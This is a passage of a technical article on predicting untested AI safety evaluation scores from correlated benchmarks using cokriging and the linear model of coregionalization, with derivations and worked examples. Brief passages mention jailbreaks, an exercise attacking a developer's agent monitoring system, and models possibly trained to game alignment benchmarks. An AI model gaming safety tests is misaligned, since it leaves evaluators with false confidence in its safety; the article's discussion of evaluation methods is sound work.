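# Predicting untested AI safety evaluation results from correlated benchmarks with cokriging and the linear model of coregionalization

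## Why predict a safety test instead of running it

Cokriging is a statistical method for predicting a variable from measurements of it and of correlated variables. It comes from mining, where engineers use it to estimate the metal content of undrilled rock. The linear model of coregionalization is the standard way to describe the correlations that cokriging needs. It treats each variable as a weighted sum of hidden functions that all the variables share. Both methods suit data with many cheap measurements and few expensive ones.

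A developer may have scores for a new AI model on dozens of tests but none on the test that a regulator or customer cares about. If earlier models' scores on that test were correlated with their scores on the others, the new model's missing score should be at least roughly predictable.

### Safety benchmarks and capability benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring AI models on them. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do. SWE-bench, for instance, measures the share of real problems from software projects that a model fixes. Safety benchmarks measure whether a model behaves acceptably, or how much harm it could help someone do. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a model on how often it gives harmful answers to prompts that invite them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists several leading models graded "Good"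 or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use. Every model tested did worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) separates dangerous capability evaluations, which test for abilities such as offensive hacking or manipulation, from alignment evaluations, which test for a propensity to use such abilities for harm. The distinction matters for prediction. Hacking draws on the same skills as other programming, so we would expect hacking scores to rise with coding scores. We have no comparable reason to expect a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests to rise with them.

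Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows both patterns. The model improved on its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, in coding and mathematics, and it matched or beat it on every cybersecurity test in the document. But several safety scores did not rise with the coding scores. Its rate of harmless responses to single requests fell slightly, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

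### Why tests go unrun

Almost all leading developers publish capability results, but Stanford HAI found that few publish results on safety benchmarks. Most cells in its table of safety benchmarks are empty, and according to AI News only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, has results on more than two of them. Developers may have run some of the missing tests and kept the results private, but outsiders lack those results either way.

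One reason to predict a safety test is that running it can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of a single run of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, at up to $2,829. A sweep of nine models over nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000. These are mostly capability tests, but safety tests of agents incur costs in the same way, because the model works through a long task and the tester pays for every step. Results also vary from run to run, and repeating the whole sweep eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

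Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A safety result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next, so in principle each needs its own tests. Pythia, a set of 16 small open models that researchers use to study training, has 154 checkpoints per model, or 2,464 in total. Hugging Face cites an estimate that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than pretraining. Outside testers rarely get the chance to run these tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently they often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

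Time and expert labour are also limited. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release. It ran a small number of tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Three weeks later, METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same 10-day window and used five tasks. METR did not try to say in that summary whether the model had particular alignment properties. Some safety work takes specialists longer. In two exercises that METR lists for 2026, one or two people spent three weeks attacking a developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents, which is too much work to repeat for every checkpoint.

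METR's staff were already making a kind of prediction when they read 212 scores to judge an ability they had little time to test. Cokriging would make that kind of prediction with a formula instead of human judgement.

For benchmarks made of fixed questions, Hugging Face reports methods that cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and leave the ranking of models nearly unchanged. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5. Prediction is therefore most useful for tests that involve long agent tasks or human experts. Unfortunately, those tests are also likely to have the fewest past results to learn from.

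### The score matrix

A score matrix is a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. In this invented example, the coding column gives the percentage of programming tasks the model solved, the refusal column gives the percentage of harmful requests it refused, and the agent safety column gives the percentage of long tasks it finished without doing anything harmful.

| AI model | Coding | Refusal | Agent safety |
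|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 85 | 68 |
| D | 85 | 75 | ? |

Nobody has run the agent safety test on model D, so that cell is empty and agent safety is the target to predict. The proxies are coding and refusal, which have both been tested on D. Real matrices have far more gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathers public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and even after it drops the emptiest rows and columns, only 23.3% of the cells contain a score.

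Predicting the missing score requires variance and covariance. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. The three known agent safety scores have a mean of 66 and squared distances of 36, 16 and 4, so their variance is about 19. The covariance of two benchmarks is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if models that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other.

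Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how similarly two benchmarks order the models. Over models A, B and C, refusal and agent safety have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and a Spearman correlation of 1, because A scores lowest, C in the middle and B highest on both. For coding and agent safety, the figures are 0.76 and 0.5.

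The simplest method fits a straight line to one proxy. A line fitted to the refusal scores predicts an agent safety score of 56 for model D, and a line fitted to the coding scores predicts 74. The predictions differ because D is the best coder of the four models and refuses least, a pattern similar to the one in Anthropic's results. Cokriging combines the proxies into one prediction, using weights that depend on how strongly each proxy correlates with the target and with the other proxy.

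The prediction can't be better than the correlations it starts from, and these come from three models. If two benchmarks' scores were independent and normally distributed, three models would still show a correlation at least as strong as 0.94, positive or negative, about one time in five.

With dozens of benchmarks, it helps to look for a few quantities that account for most of the variation in scores. Principal components are weighted sums of the benchmark scores, with the squared weights in each sum adding up to one. The first has the largest variance across models that any such sum can have, and each later one has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A factor is an assumed hidden variable that affects several benchmarks, such as a general ability that raises scores in coding, mathematics and science. If a few factors account for most of the variance,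 a few scores may be enough to estimate where a new model stands on them, but a safety benchmark that depends on something else will still be hard to predict.

### A method from mining

Around 1950 the South African mining engineer Danie Krige tried to estimate gold grades in the Witwatersrand reef from a few boreholes. The French mathematician Georges Matheron turned Krige's work into a general theory, and in 1960 he named the technique *krigeage*, or kriging in English. Kriging estimates the grade at an undrilled spot as a weighted average of the grades at drilled ones. The weights are those that minimize the expected squared error. They depend on how strongly grades at two places correlate, which usually falls with distance.

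Ore often contains more than one metal, and Matheron was studying how lead and silver grades are related in drill cores as early as 1954. Suppose a company can assay lead cheaply but silver costs more. With cokriging, it can measure lead in every hole and silver in a few, use those few to estimate how the two metals vary together, and then use the lead readings to improve its silver estimates everywhere else.

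When the method is applied to AI, models take the place of boreholes, benchmarks take the place of metals, and running a benchmark takes the place of the assay. Distance is harder to carry over, because AI models don't have coordinates on a map as boreholes do. Someone has to decide what makes two models close, and the prediction depends on that choice. Two models might count as close if they have the same developer, if they had a similar amount of training, or if one is a further-trained version of the other.

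### Predicting results as a test of understanding

Prediction has uses besides saving money. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan notes that users will put a released model in far more situations than any tester can. A test result is useful only if someone understands how it carries over to those situations. Chan proposes checking that understanding directly, which he calls a prediction evaluation.

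In Chan's main example, a regulator must approve a model before its developer can release it. The developer submits the model with an initial set of test results. The regulator builds a second set of tests with more varied inputs, describes them to the developer in detail, and makes sure the developer can't run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each new test, and the regulator compares the predictions with what the model does. If the developer is right only about half the time, its predictions are no better than random guessing, and the regulator might ask for more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve.

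Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Statistical predictions, including those from cokriging, should face the same comparison. If a formula that uses forty benchmark scores predicts no better than a guess from model size, the scores have added no useful information about safety. The direction of an error also matters for any method of prediction. Overestimating a model's safety may do more damage than underestimating it, but a regulator who punishes only overestimates gives developers a reason to make all their predictions pessimistic.

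Chan acknowledges that running more tests may be simpler than predicting their results. If the extra tests also come out well, a developer might reasonably trust the model even though some individual results were a surprise. This seems right when tests are quick and inexpensive, but the objection is much weaker for an agent test that costs thousands of dollars a run or needs weeks of a specialist's time. Chan also notes that people may turn out to be uniformly bad at predicting test results, in which case there would be little point in checking each developer separately.

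Cokriging also falls somewhat short of Chan's aim. Chan wants accurate predictions to come from some insight into how the model's behaviour generalises, and suggests grading the predictor's reasoning along with the answer. Cokriging doesn't explain why a model refuses a request. It relies only on past correlations between scores, so a correct prediction is evidence that those correlations still hold and little more.

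In mining, those grounds are usually good enough, because the lead in the rock doesn't change when a company starts using it to find silver. AI developers, however, do change their models between releases, sometimes with particular benchmarks in mind. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks while outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. A model trained that way could score well on every proxy and badly on the test that nobody ran. Whether cokriging can fill the empty cell therefore depends less on the statistics than on whether the correlations learned from past models hold for the next one.

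## How cokriging and the linear model of coregionalization work

The simplest form of cokriging predicts a new model's missing score from its results on the proxy benchmarks, and uses earlier models' scores only to estimate how the benchmarks correlate. With the linear model of coregionalization (LMC), the prediction can also use similar models' scores on the target benchmark.

### Deriving the weights

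The first step is to put all the benchmarks on one scale by subtracting each benchmark's mean from its scores and dividing the result by the benchmark's standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance. A standardized score of +1 is then one standard deviation above the benchmark's mean. On this scale every benchmark has a variance of 1, so the covariance of two benchmarks equals their correlation.

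Let $z_T$ be the new model's unknown score on the target and $z_A$ the column of its scores on the proxies. $R_{AA}$ is the square table of correlations between the proxies, with ones on the diagonal. $R_{TA}$ is the row of correlations between the target and each proxy, and $R_{AT}$ holds the same numbers as a column. If the prediction is $w z_A$, where $w$ is a row of weights, its expected squared error is

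$$\mathrm{E}\left[(z_T - w z_A)^2\right] = 1 - 2\,w R_{AT} + w R_{AA} w^{\top}.$$

The 1 is the target's own variance. The middle term lowers the error when the weights favour proxies that move with the target. The last term raises it, because the prediction varies whenever the proxies do. The error is smallest where its slope with respect to every weight is zero, which happens when $w R_{AA} = R_{TA}$. Solving for the weights gives the prediction:

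$$\hat z_T = R_{TA} R_{AA}^{-1} z_A.$$

Putting these weights back into the error formula gives the residual variance, the part of the target's variance that the proxies leave unexplained:

$$1 - R_{TA} R_{AA}^{-1} R_{AT}.$$

The inverse $R_{AA}^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between the proxies. Without it, ten near-copies of one benchmark would count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The residual variance depends on the correlations but not on the new model's scores. A tester can therefore work out how much a set of proxies would help before running any of them. But a very unusual model gets the same error estimate as an ordinary one.

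Geostatisticians call this method simple cokriging because it treats the means as known. *Ordinary Cokriging Revisited* (Goovaerts, 1998) compares it with ordinary cokriging, which re-estimates the means from nearby data. Soil scientists and miners usually prefer the ordinary version because average metal levels vary across a region. Average benchmark scores also change as models improve, so a mean over all past models may be out of date.

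The usual form of ordinary cokriging makes the weights on each proxy sum to zero. If the new model's own result is the only value of that proxy in the calculation, its weight must therefore be zero, so it has no effect on the prediction. Goovaerts describes a variant that avoids this by shifting the proxy's values to match the target's mean and requiring only that all the weights together sum to one.

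### An example with two proxies

Suppose proxy 1 has a correlation of 0.89 with the target, a figure from a study of eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. Proxy 2 has a correlation of −0.70 with the target and −0.70 with proxy 1. With two proxies, the matrix formula reduces to ordinary arithmetic:

$$w_1 = \frac{0.89 - (-0.70)(-0.70)}{1 - 0.70^2} = \frac{0.40}{0.51} \approx 0.78$$

$$w_2 = \frac{-0.70 - (-0.70)(0.89)}{1 - 0.70^2} = \frac{-0.077}{0.51} \approx -0.15$$

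Alone, proxy 1 explains 79% (0.89²) of the target's variance, and proxy 2 explains 49%. Together they explain only 80%. If proxy 2 were related to the target only through proxy 1, its correlation with the target would be −0.62, the product of the correlation between the proxies (−0.70) and proxy 1's correlation with the target (0.89). Proxy 2's actual correlation with the target is −0.70, and only the small difference between −0.62 and −0.70 is new information.

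A weaker proxy would be far more useful if it were uncorrelated with proxy 1. With a correlation of only 0.40 with the target, it would raise the explained share to 95%. A tester who already has one good proxy should therefore look for benchmarks that measure something else, even if they correlate only modestly with the target.

For a new model that scores +1 on proxy 1 and −1 on proxy 2, the predicted target score is about 0.9. The residual variance is 0.196, so the residual standard deviation is 0.44. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% range runs from just above 0 to about 1.8. Even with 80% of the variance explained, we can conclude little more than that this model is probably above average.

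### Noise in the tests

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a second run or a different sample of questions would give a slightly different result. Suppose each observed proxy score is an underlying score plus an independent error. Because the errors don't correlate with anything else, they add to each benchmark's variance but don't change the covariances between benchmarks. The weights therefore become $R_{TA}(R_{AA} + D)^{-1}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the error variances.

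If proxy 1 in the example has an error variance of 0.25, its weight falls from 0.78 to 0.53, and the weight on proxy 2 grows in magnitude from −0.15 to −0.33. Proxy 1 alone then explains 63% of the variance in the target. Adding proxy 2 raises this to 70%, whereas proxy 2 was nearly redundant when proxy 1 was measured without error.

The size of the error depends heavily on the number of test items. A model that passes 80% of 200 independent questions has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If underlying scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the error variance is 0.08 on the standardized scale. With 25 long agent tasks and the same pass rate, the standard error is 8 points and the error variance is 0.64.

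A forecaster can easily count this noise twice, because correlations calculated from published scores already include it, which pulls them toward zero. The diagonal needs an extra term only if the correlations describe underlying scores, or if the new model's test was noisier than the earlier ones. If the residual variance describes the underlying target score, forecasting the result of one actual run also requires adding the target's own error variance.

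The correlations themselves are a much larger source of error. Cokriging on the invented score matrix of models A to D predicts an agent safety score of 62 for model D, between the 56 and 74 that the single proxies gave. The formula also gives a residual variance of exactly zero, because a plane has three adjustable numbers and can always fit three models perfectly, and the formula treats the resulting correlations as certain. With few models, the residual variance is a poor guide to the real error, and the only reliable check is to predict the scores of models held out of the fitting.

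### The linear model of coregionalization

Simple cokriging does not directly use other models' scores on the target benchmark. These scores can be useful. If a developer has already run the agent safety test on a model's predecessor, for example, that result would probably help predict the new model's score. To use the results of similar models, as kriging uses nearby boreholes, we need the covariance between the score of model $x$ on benchmark $d$ and the score of model $x'$ on benchmark $d'$, for every pair of cells in the score matrix.

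The LMC supplies these covariances. In the form given by *Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions* (2011), a review by Álvarez, Rosasco and Lawrence, every benchmark is a weighted sum of hidden functions:

$$f_d(x) = \sum_{q} \sum_{i} a^{i}_{d,q}\, u^{i}_{q}(x).$$

Here $x$ describes an AI model, and $f_d(x)$ is that model's underlying score on benchmark $d$. The hidden functions $u$ are independent of one another, and all the benchmarks share them. The index $q$ sorts them into groups. Functions in the same group have the same kernel $k_q(x, x')$, which gives the strength of the resemblance between two models at that scale. The weights $a$ say how much each function contributes to each benchmark. Multiplying out the sums gives

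$$\mathrm{cov}\left[f_d(x), f_{d'}(x')\right] = \sum_{q} (B_q)_{dd'}\, k_q(x, x'),$$

or, for all the benchmarks at once, $K(x, x') = \sum_q B_q\, k_q(x, x')$. Each $B_q$ is a coregionalization matrix. It has one row and one column per benchmark, with variances on its diagonal and covariances off it.

Every $B_q$ must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the benchmarks can have a negative variance. A matrix with variances of 1 and a covariance of 1.2 is not positive semidefinite, because the difference between the two benchmarks would have a variance of −0.4. Building the matrices from weights on hidden functions guarantees that they are positive semidefinite.

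A fitted LMC from soil science shows why more than one matrix is useful. Goovaerts modelled cadmium and nickel in topsoil with three components. One captures variation too local for the sampling to resolve, and the other two have ranges of 200 metres and 1.3 kilometres. The fitted matrices give a correlation between the metals of 0.33 in the most local component and 0.88 in the widest one. Only cadmium varies in the 200-metre component, so the metals have no shared variation there. The ordinary correlation over all the sites is 0.49, which describes none of the three components well.

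Prediction then follows the same pattern as before. Put every observed score, for every model and benchmark, into one long column $y$, measured as distances from the benchmark means. If $K$ holds the LMC covariances among those scores, $\Sigma$ their error variances and $K_*$ the covariances between the missing cell and each observed one, the prediction and its variance are

$$\hat f_* = K_* (K + \Sigma)^{-1} y, \qquad v_* = K_{**} - K_* (K + \Sigma)^{-1} K_*^{\top},$$

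where $K_{**}$ is the missing cell's own variance. Machine learning researchers know the same calculation as a multi-task or multi-output Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables in which any finite number have a joint normal distribution, and "task" is their word for what this field calls a benchmark.

### What makes two AI models close

For an AI model, the analyst has to choose what $x$ records and which kernel to apply to it.

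| What $x$ records | A possible kernel | What the matching $B_q$ describes |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 1 for two models from the same family, otherwise 0 | How benchmarks vary together between families |
| Training run | 1 for two checkpoints of the same run, otherwise 0 | How benchmarks vary together between runs |
| Release date | Falls smoothly as the gap in time grows | Trends that many developers share |
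| Training compute | Falls smoothly as the ratio of compute grows | Effects of scale |
| The model itself | 1 for a model with itself, otherwise 0 | Whatever is peculiar to a single model |

A common choice for the smooth kernels is $\exp(-(x - x')^2/\ell^2)$, where the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It makes sense to measure compute on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling counts the same for small and large models. An analyst can also multiply kernels. For example, the product of a family kernel and a release-date kernel would assign higher similarity to successive versions from one developer than to versions released several years apart.

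None of these descriptions fully works. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and a model that one company trains on another company's outputs belongs partly to both families. An alternative is to derive the distances from the models' behavior.

Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, measure how similar models are by comparing their answers. They convert each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. To compare two models, they pair every question the first model answered with every question the second answered, and calculate how similar the two answers in each pair are. They average these similarities, giving more weight to pairs of similar questions, and use the results to place the models on a low-dimensional map.

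The two models don't need to have answered the same questions, which matters because 59% of model pairs in Every Eval Ever, a public collection of benchmark results, have no benchmark in common. The gain from better distances between models varies by score table. On 45 models from Every Eval Ever, predictions from the map had a mean absolute error of 0.070, compared with 0.096 for a method that used only the score table. On 93 models from another collection, HELM, the errors were 0.104 and 0.105.

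*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives each model coordinates based on the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of texts. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, scores predicted from these coordinates had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual scores. This is encouraging for capability tests, but the coordinates may not separate two versions of a model that differ only in how they respond to harmful requests, because the two might assign nearly the same probabilities to ordinary text.

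The last row of the table leads back to simple cokriging. If the only kernel equals 1 for a model with itself and 0 otherwise, every model is an independent draw from the same population. The new model's target score then has zero covariance with other models' scores, so those scores get no weight. The prediction reduces to $R_{TA} R_{AA}^{-1} z_A$, which is ordinary linear regression of the target on the proxies. The fuller method differs from regression only if the distances between models carry information.

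### An example with two scales

The intrinsic coregionalization model (ICM) is the simplest version of the LMC with a real kernel over models. It has a single coregionalization matrix, so $K(x, x') = B\,k(x, x')$. The kernel $k$ may be a sum of kernels for several scales, but the correlations between benchmarks must be the same at every scale. *Multi-fidelity surrogates for mechanics of composites* (2026), a review of related methods in engineering, notes that this is restrictive when correlations between outputs vary across the input space.

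An invented example makes the restriction concrete. Let the proxy be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the target the share of harmless requests that it answers. Developers who put more work into safety training might do well on both, so family averages rise together. Within one family, though, the versions that refuse more harmful requests might also refuse more harmless ones. Suppose the coregionalization matrices are

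$$B_{\text{family}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The family kernel equals 1 for two models from the same family, and the model kernel equals 1 only when a model is compared with itself. For a model from a family that nobody has tested, we add the two matrices. The proxy then has variance 1 and covariance 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 with the target, so the prediction has slope +0.1. If we know the family's level on both benchmarks, only the single-model matrix remains, and the slope is −0.3/0.5 = −0.6.

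For example, a family might have a level of +1 on both benchmarks and two new models with proxy scores of +1.5 and +0.5. Ignoring families gives predicted target scores of 0.15 and 0.05. A prediction that uses the family level starts at +1 and subtracts 0.6 times the difference between the model's proxy score and the family level, which gives 0.7 and 1.3. The two methods rank the models in opposite orders.

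In practice, we know a family's level only from its tested members, so the slope changes gradually as results come in for other models in the family.

| Earlier family members tested on both benchmarks | Slope on the new model's proxy score | Residual variance of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.44 |
| 5 | −0.57 | 0.37 |
| Family level known exactly | −0.60 | 0.32 |

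A single tested predecessor reverses the sign of the slope and nearly halves the residual variance. This is the strongest reason for a developer with a long line of similar models to prefer an LMC to plain regression.

No ICM can reproduce these slopes, because its family matrix and single-model matrix are both multiples of the same $B$. The slope is the covariance divided by the proxy's variance, so the multiple cancels. If the slope is +0.1 for an unknown family, it stays at +0.1 however many relatives have been tested. The relation in an ICM fitted to these data would have to fall between the positive one across families and the negative one within them, and would probably be close to zero.

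### Fitting the model

The calculations so far took the matrices as given, but an analyst has to estimate them from the score matrix. There are two main ways to do this.

Geostatisticians usually start from variograms, which plot half the average squared difference between the values at two places against the distance between them. For two variables, the cross-variogram replaces the squared difference with the product of the two variables' differences. The analyst then looks for positive semidefinite matrices that reproduce all the curves together.

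With the family and single-model kernels, this takes only two averages. In the invented example, the cross-variogram would average −0.3 among pairs of models from the same family, which is the covariance in the single-model matrix. It would average 0.1 among pairs from different families, which is the sum of the covariances at both scales. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the family covariance of 0.4. Anyone can do this in a spreadsheet, so it is a useful first check on real data before fitting anything more elaborate.

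The other way is to choose the values that make the observed scores most probable. Writing $C = K + \Sigma$ for the covariance of the $n$ observed scores, the quantity to maximize is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^{\top} C^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2} \log |C| - \tfrac{n}{2} \log 2\pi.$$

The first term favours covariances under which the observed scores are unsurprising, and the second penalizes covariances so broad that they would fit almost anything. *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction*, by Bonilla, Chai and Williams, applied this approach to the ICM. It wrote the coregionalization matrix as $LL^{\top}$, with $L$ a triangular matrix, so that the matrix stays positive semidefinite while its entries are fitted.

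One of their tests resembles benchmark prediction. They predicted how much a sequence of code transformations would speed up each of 11 programs, so the sequences correspond to AI models and the programs to benchmarks. They trained on 16 to 128 sequences per program. Modelling the programs together cut the error on one program by up to a factor of six compared with modelling it alone. On another program, where the inputs explained little of the variation, the joint model did slightly worse.

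#### Too many numbers to estimate

A full coregionalization matrix for $M$ benchmarks has $M(M+1)/2$ free numbers. For the 133 benchmarks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, that is 8,911 numbers at each scale, more than three times as many as there are scores in the table. The usual remedy is a low-rank matrix, which assumes that a few hidden functions produce most of the covariance. Comlek, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Modeling for Engineering Applications with Sparse Data*, give the general form as

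$$B_q = W_q W_q^{\top} + \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q).$$

The matrix $W_q$ has one column for each hidden function, and $\gamma_q$ holds the variance specific to each benchmark. Using two hidden functions reduces the 8,911 numbers to 399.

Leaving out $\gamma_q$ would save a few more parameters, but it would be a mistake for a safety target. Without it, two hidden functions determine every underlying score, so two noise-free proxies would usually be enough to predict any target perfectly. A safety test that measures something the other benchmarks miss would then get a residual variance of zero, when it should be large. $\gamma_q$ is hard to separate from test noise if each model was run on each test only once, because both appear on the diagonal. Repeated runs of the same test on the same model make it possible to tell them apart.

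A table can also include many models but few families. A hundred models from ten families give only ten observations of how family averages vary together, so the family matrix will be uncertain even if the single-model matrix is not. The family matrix is the more important of the two for predicting results for a new developer's first model.

Raghavan, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar shortage in *Multitask Scanning Probe Microscopy*, where they mapped a wafer's roughness with two microscope modes and only 35 observations in total. They chose an ICM, explaining that an LMC could separate a wide gradient common to all modes from finer detail visible in only one, but might need more observations for a stable fit. They first measured five sites in both modes, because paired measurements make the correlation between modes easier to estimate. The AI equivalent of these sites is a set of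 models that have taken both the target and the proxies. If models are independent draws and none has taken both, the data contain no information about the correlation.

Extra proxy results are also a weak substitute for target results. Comlek and colleagues used a second function to help predict a standard engineering test function, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two. With five samples of each, the typical error was 4.08. Doubling the samples of the second function lowered the error only to 4.00, while doubling the samples of the target function lowered it to 1.18. A safety test that only five models have taken will be hard to predict, even with many capability scores.

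#### Computing cost

The main computation is inverting the covariance matrix of all the observed scores. Nuijten, van Pelt and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Factor Graph Approach to Scalable Multi-Output Gaussian Process Regression* that this work grows with the cube of the product of the number of inputs and the number of outputs, which rules out the exact method for large data sets such as long electricity records. They propose a faster approximation for inputs with few dimensions.

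Benchmark tables are small enough that the covariance matrix can be inverted directly. Empty cells can be handled by deleting their rows and columns from the matrix, as Watanabe (2025) shows in *Derivation of Output Correlation Inferences for Multi-Output (aka Multi-Task) Gaussian Process*. For a table with 2,600 scores, each inversion then takes on the order of twenty billion operations. Fitting repeats this a few hundred times, which still takes only minutes on an ordinary computer and costs far less than one run of an agent benchmark.

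### When cokriging adds nothing

Proxy scores from earlier models do not always improve the prediction for a new model that has taken no tests, such as a planned model with a known compute budget. If the ICM holds, the measurements have no noise, and the earlier models have results on every benchmark, the best prediction of the new model's target score uses only the earlier models' target scores.

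The proof is short. Let $K_x$ be the matrix of kernel values between the earlier models and $k_*$ the column of kernel values between them and the new one. The sign $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of another. The cokriging weights are

$$(B \otimes k_*)^{\top} (B \otimes K_x)^{-1} = (B B^{-1}) \otimes (k_*^{\top} K_x^{-1}) = I \otimes (k_*^{\top} K_x^{-1}).$$

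The matrix $B$ contains all the model's information about correlations between benchmarks, but it cancels with its inverse, so each benchmark's prediction depends only on that benchmark's past scores. Bonilla and colleagues derived this result for multi-task Gaussian processes, then learned that geostatisticians already called it autokrigeability, a term that appears in Hans Wackernagel's textbook *Multivariate Geostatistics*.

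gstlearn's *Comparing Kriging and CoKriging*, a tutorial for a geostatistics software library, checks the result with numbers. It uses two variables, two data points and matrices that are multiples of each other. Kriging one variable by itself gives weights of 0.250 and 0.069. Cokriging gives the same weights on that variable and exactly zero on the other.

In another of the tutorial's examples, the cancellation works in only one direction. Variable 2 equals twice variable 1 plus independent variation. Variable 2 gets no weight in predicting variable 1, but variable 1 does get weight in predicting variable 2. This fits a more general condition that Goovaerts states for simple and ordinary cokriging. When both variables are sampled at the same sites, the proxy gets no weight if its covariance with the target is proportional, at every distance, to the target's covariance with itself.

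Independent test noise breaks the exact cancellation because it adds a term to the diagonal that is not a multiple of $B$. An LMC whose matrices differ between scales generally breaks it too. Goovaerts also cites Helterbrand and Cressie (1994) as finding that the proxy keeps some weight in the variant of ordinary cokriging where all the weights together sum to one. But avoiding the cancellation doesn't guarantee a worthwhile gain. *Fixed Rank co-Kriging* (2026) notes that cokriging often fails to beat kriging in practice, and that the benefit depends on the square of the correlation and on which variables are measured at which locations.

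### The useful case is a missing target

The cancellation does not apply when the proxies have been measured where the target is missing. Goovaerts tested both situations on heavy metals in soil, using 259 sites for fitting and 100 for checking the predictions. Cokriging did no better than kriging when all the metals were missing at the test sites, but the errors fell when only the target metal was missing, by about half for copper and lead.

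| Target metal | Kriging | Cokriging, all metals missing at the test site | Cokriging, only the target missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Copper | 15.4 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| Lead | 20.9 | 21.4 | 10.8 |

The figures are mean absolute errors in milligrams per kilogram for the standard form of ordinary cokriging. Predictions for copper and lead improved most because the two metals have a correlation of 0.78 with each other. Cadmium's strongest correlation was 0.67, with zinc, and its error fell by only 12%.

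Goovaerts also counted how often the predictions put a site on the wrong side of a legal limit for contamination. A regulator would probably want a similar measure for predicted safety scores. For copper, the share of misclassified sites fell from 8% with kriging to 3%. For cadmium, it fell from 35% but was still 26%, despite a clear improvement in average error.

In a further test, Goovaerts used the secondary metals' readings from only the test site, not the surrounding sites. With the best variant, the error for copper was 7.1, slightly lower than with all the data. Nearly all the benefit came from the proxies measured at the same site as the missing target.

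An untested AI model with a full set of proxy scores is like these test sites. Its own proxy scores should contribute most to the prediction, and older models' proxy scores should matter mainly for estimating the correlations. A special form of cokriging for cheap and expensive versions of one measurement relies on the same pattern of missing data.

### What researchers have fitted to AI models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an LMC fitted to AI benchmark scores, whether for safety or for capabilities. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) is the closest use of the full method. It fits multi-output Gaussian processes to learning curves, which track one kind of performance as a model's training or size changes. The curves came from small language models and translation models, with at most 30 per data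 set, and the method could predict curves for which there were no measurements. A score matrix instead compares many kinds of behaviour across finished models.

Work on benchmark scores has so far used one half of the LMC or the other. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) describes a method by Smola that treats a model's benchmark scores as jointly normal with a single covariance matrix. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests a similar method on Smola's data, kernel ridge regression with a matrix of similarities between benchmarks. Both methods amount to simple cokriging because they use a matrix $B$ but treat the AI models as independent draws.

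Helm and colleagues instead place the models on a map and fit a separate prediction for each benchmark, so they have distances between models but no coregionalization matrix. Distances and a coregionalization matrix can be combined mathematically, but the obstacle is probably a lack of data. An LMC with a family scale needs several tested models from each of many families, and few safety benchmarks have that many results.

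## What a changed correlation does to the prediction

If the benchmarks correlate differently among new models than among earlier ones, both the cokriging weights and the residual variance will be wrong. The residual variance is the forecaster's only built-in measure of how much to trust the prediction.

### How far a correlation can fall

Suppose there is one proxy. Let $r$ be its correlation with the target among earlier models and $s$ the correlation among new ones, and let both benchmarks keep their old means and a variance of 1. The forecaster predicts $r z_A$, so the expected squared error is

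$$\mathrm{E}\left[(z_T - r z_A)^2\right] = 1 - 2rs + r^2 = (1 - s^2) + (r - s)^2.$$

The term $1 - s^2$ is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the new correlation, and $(r - s)^2$ is the error added by using the old one.

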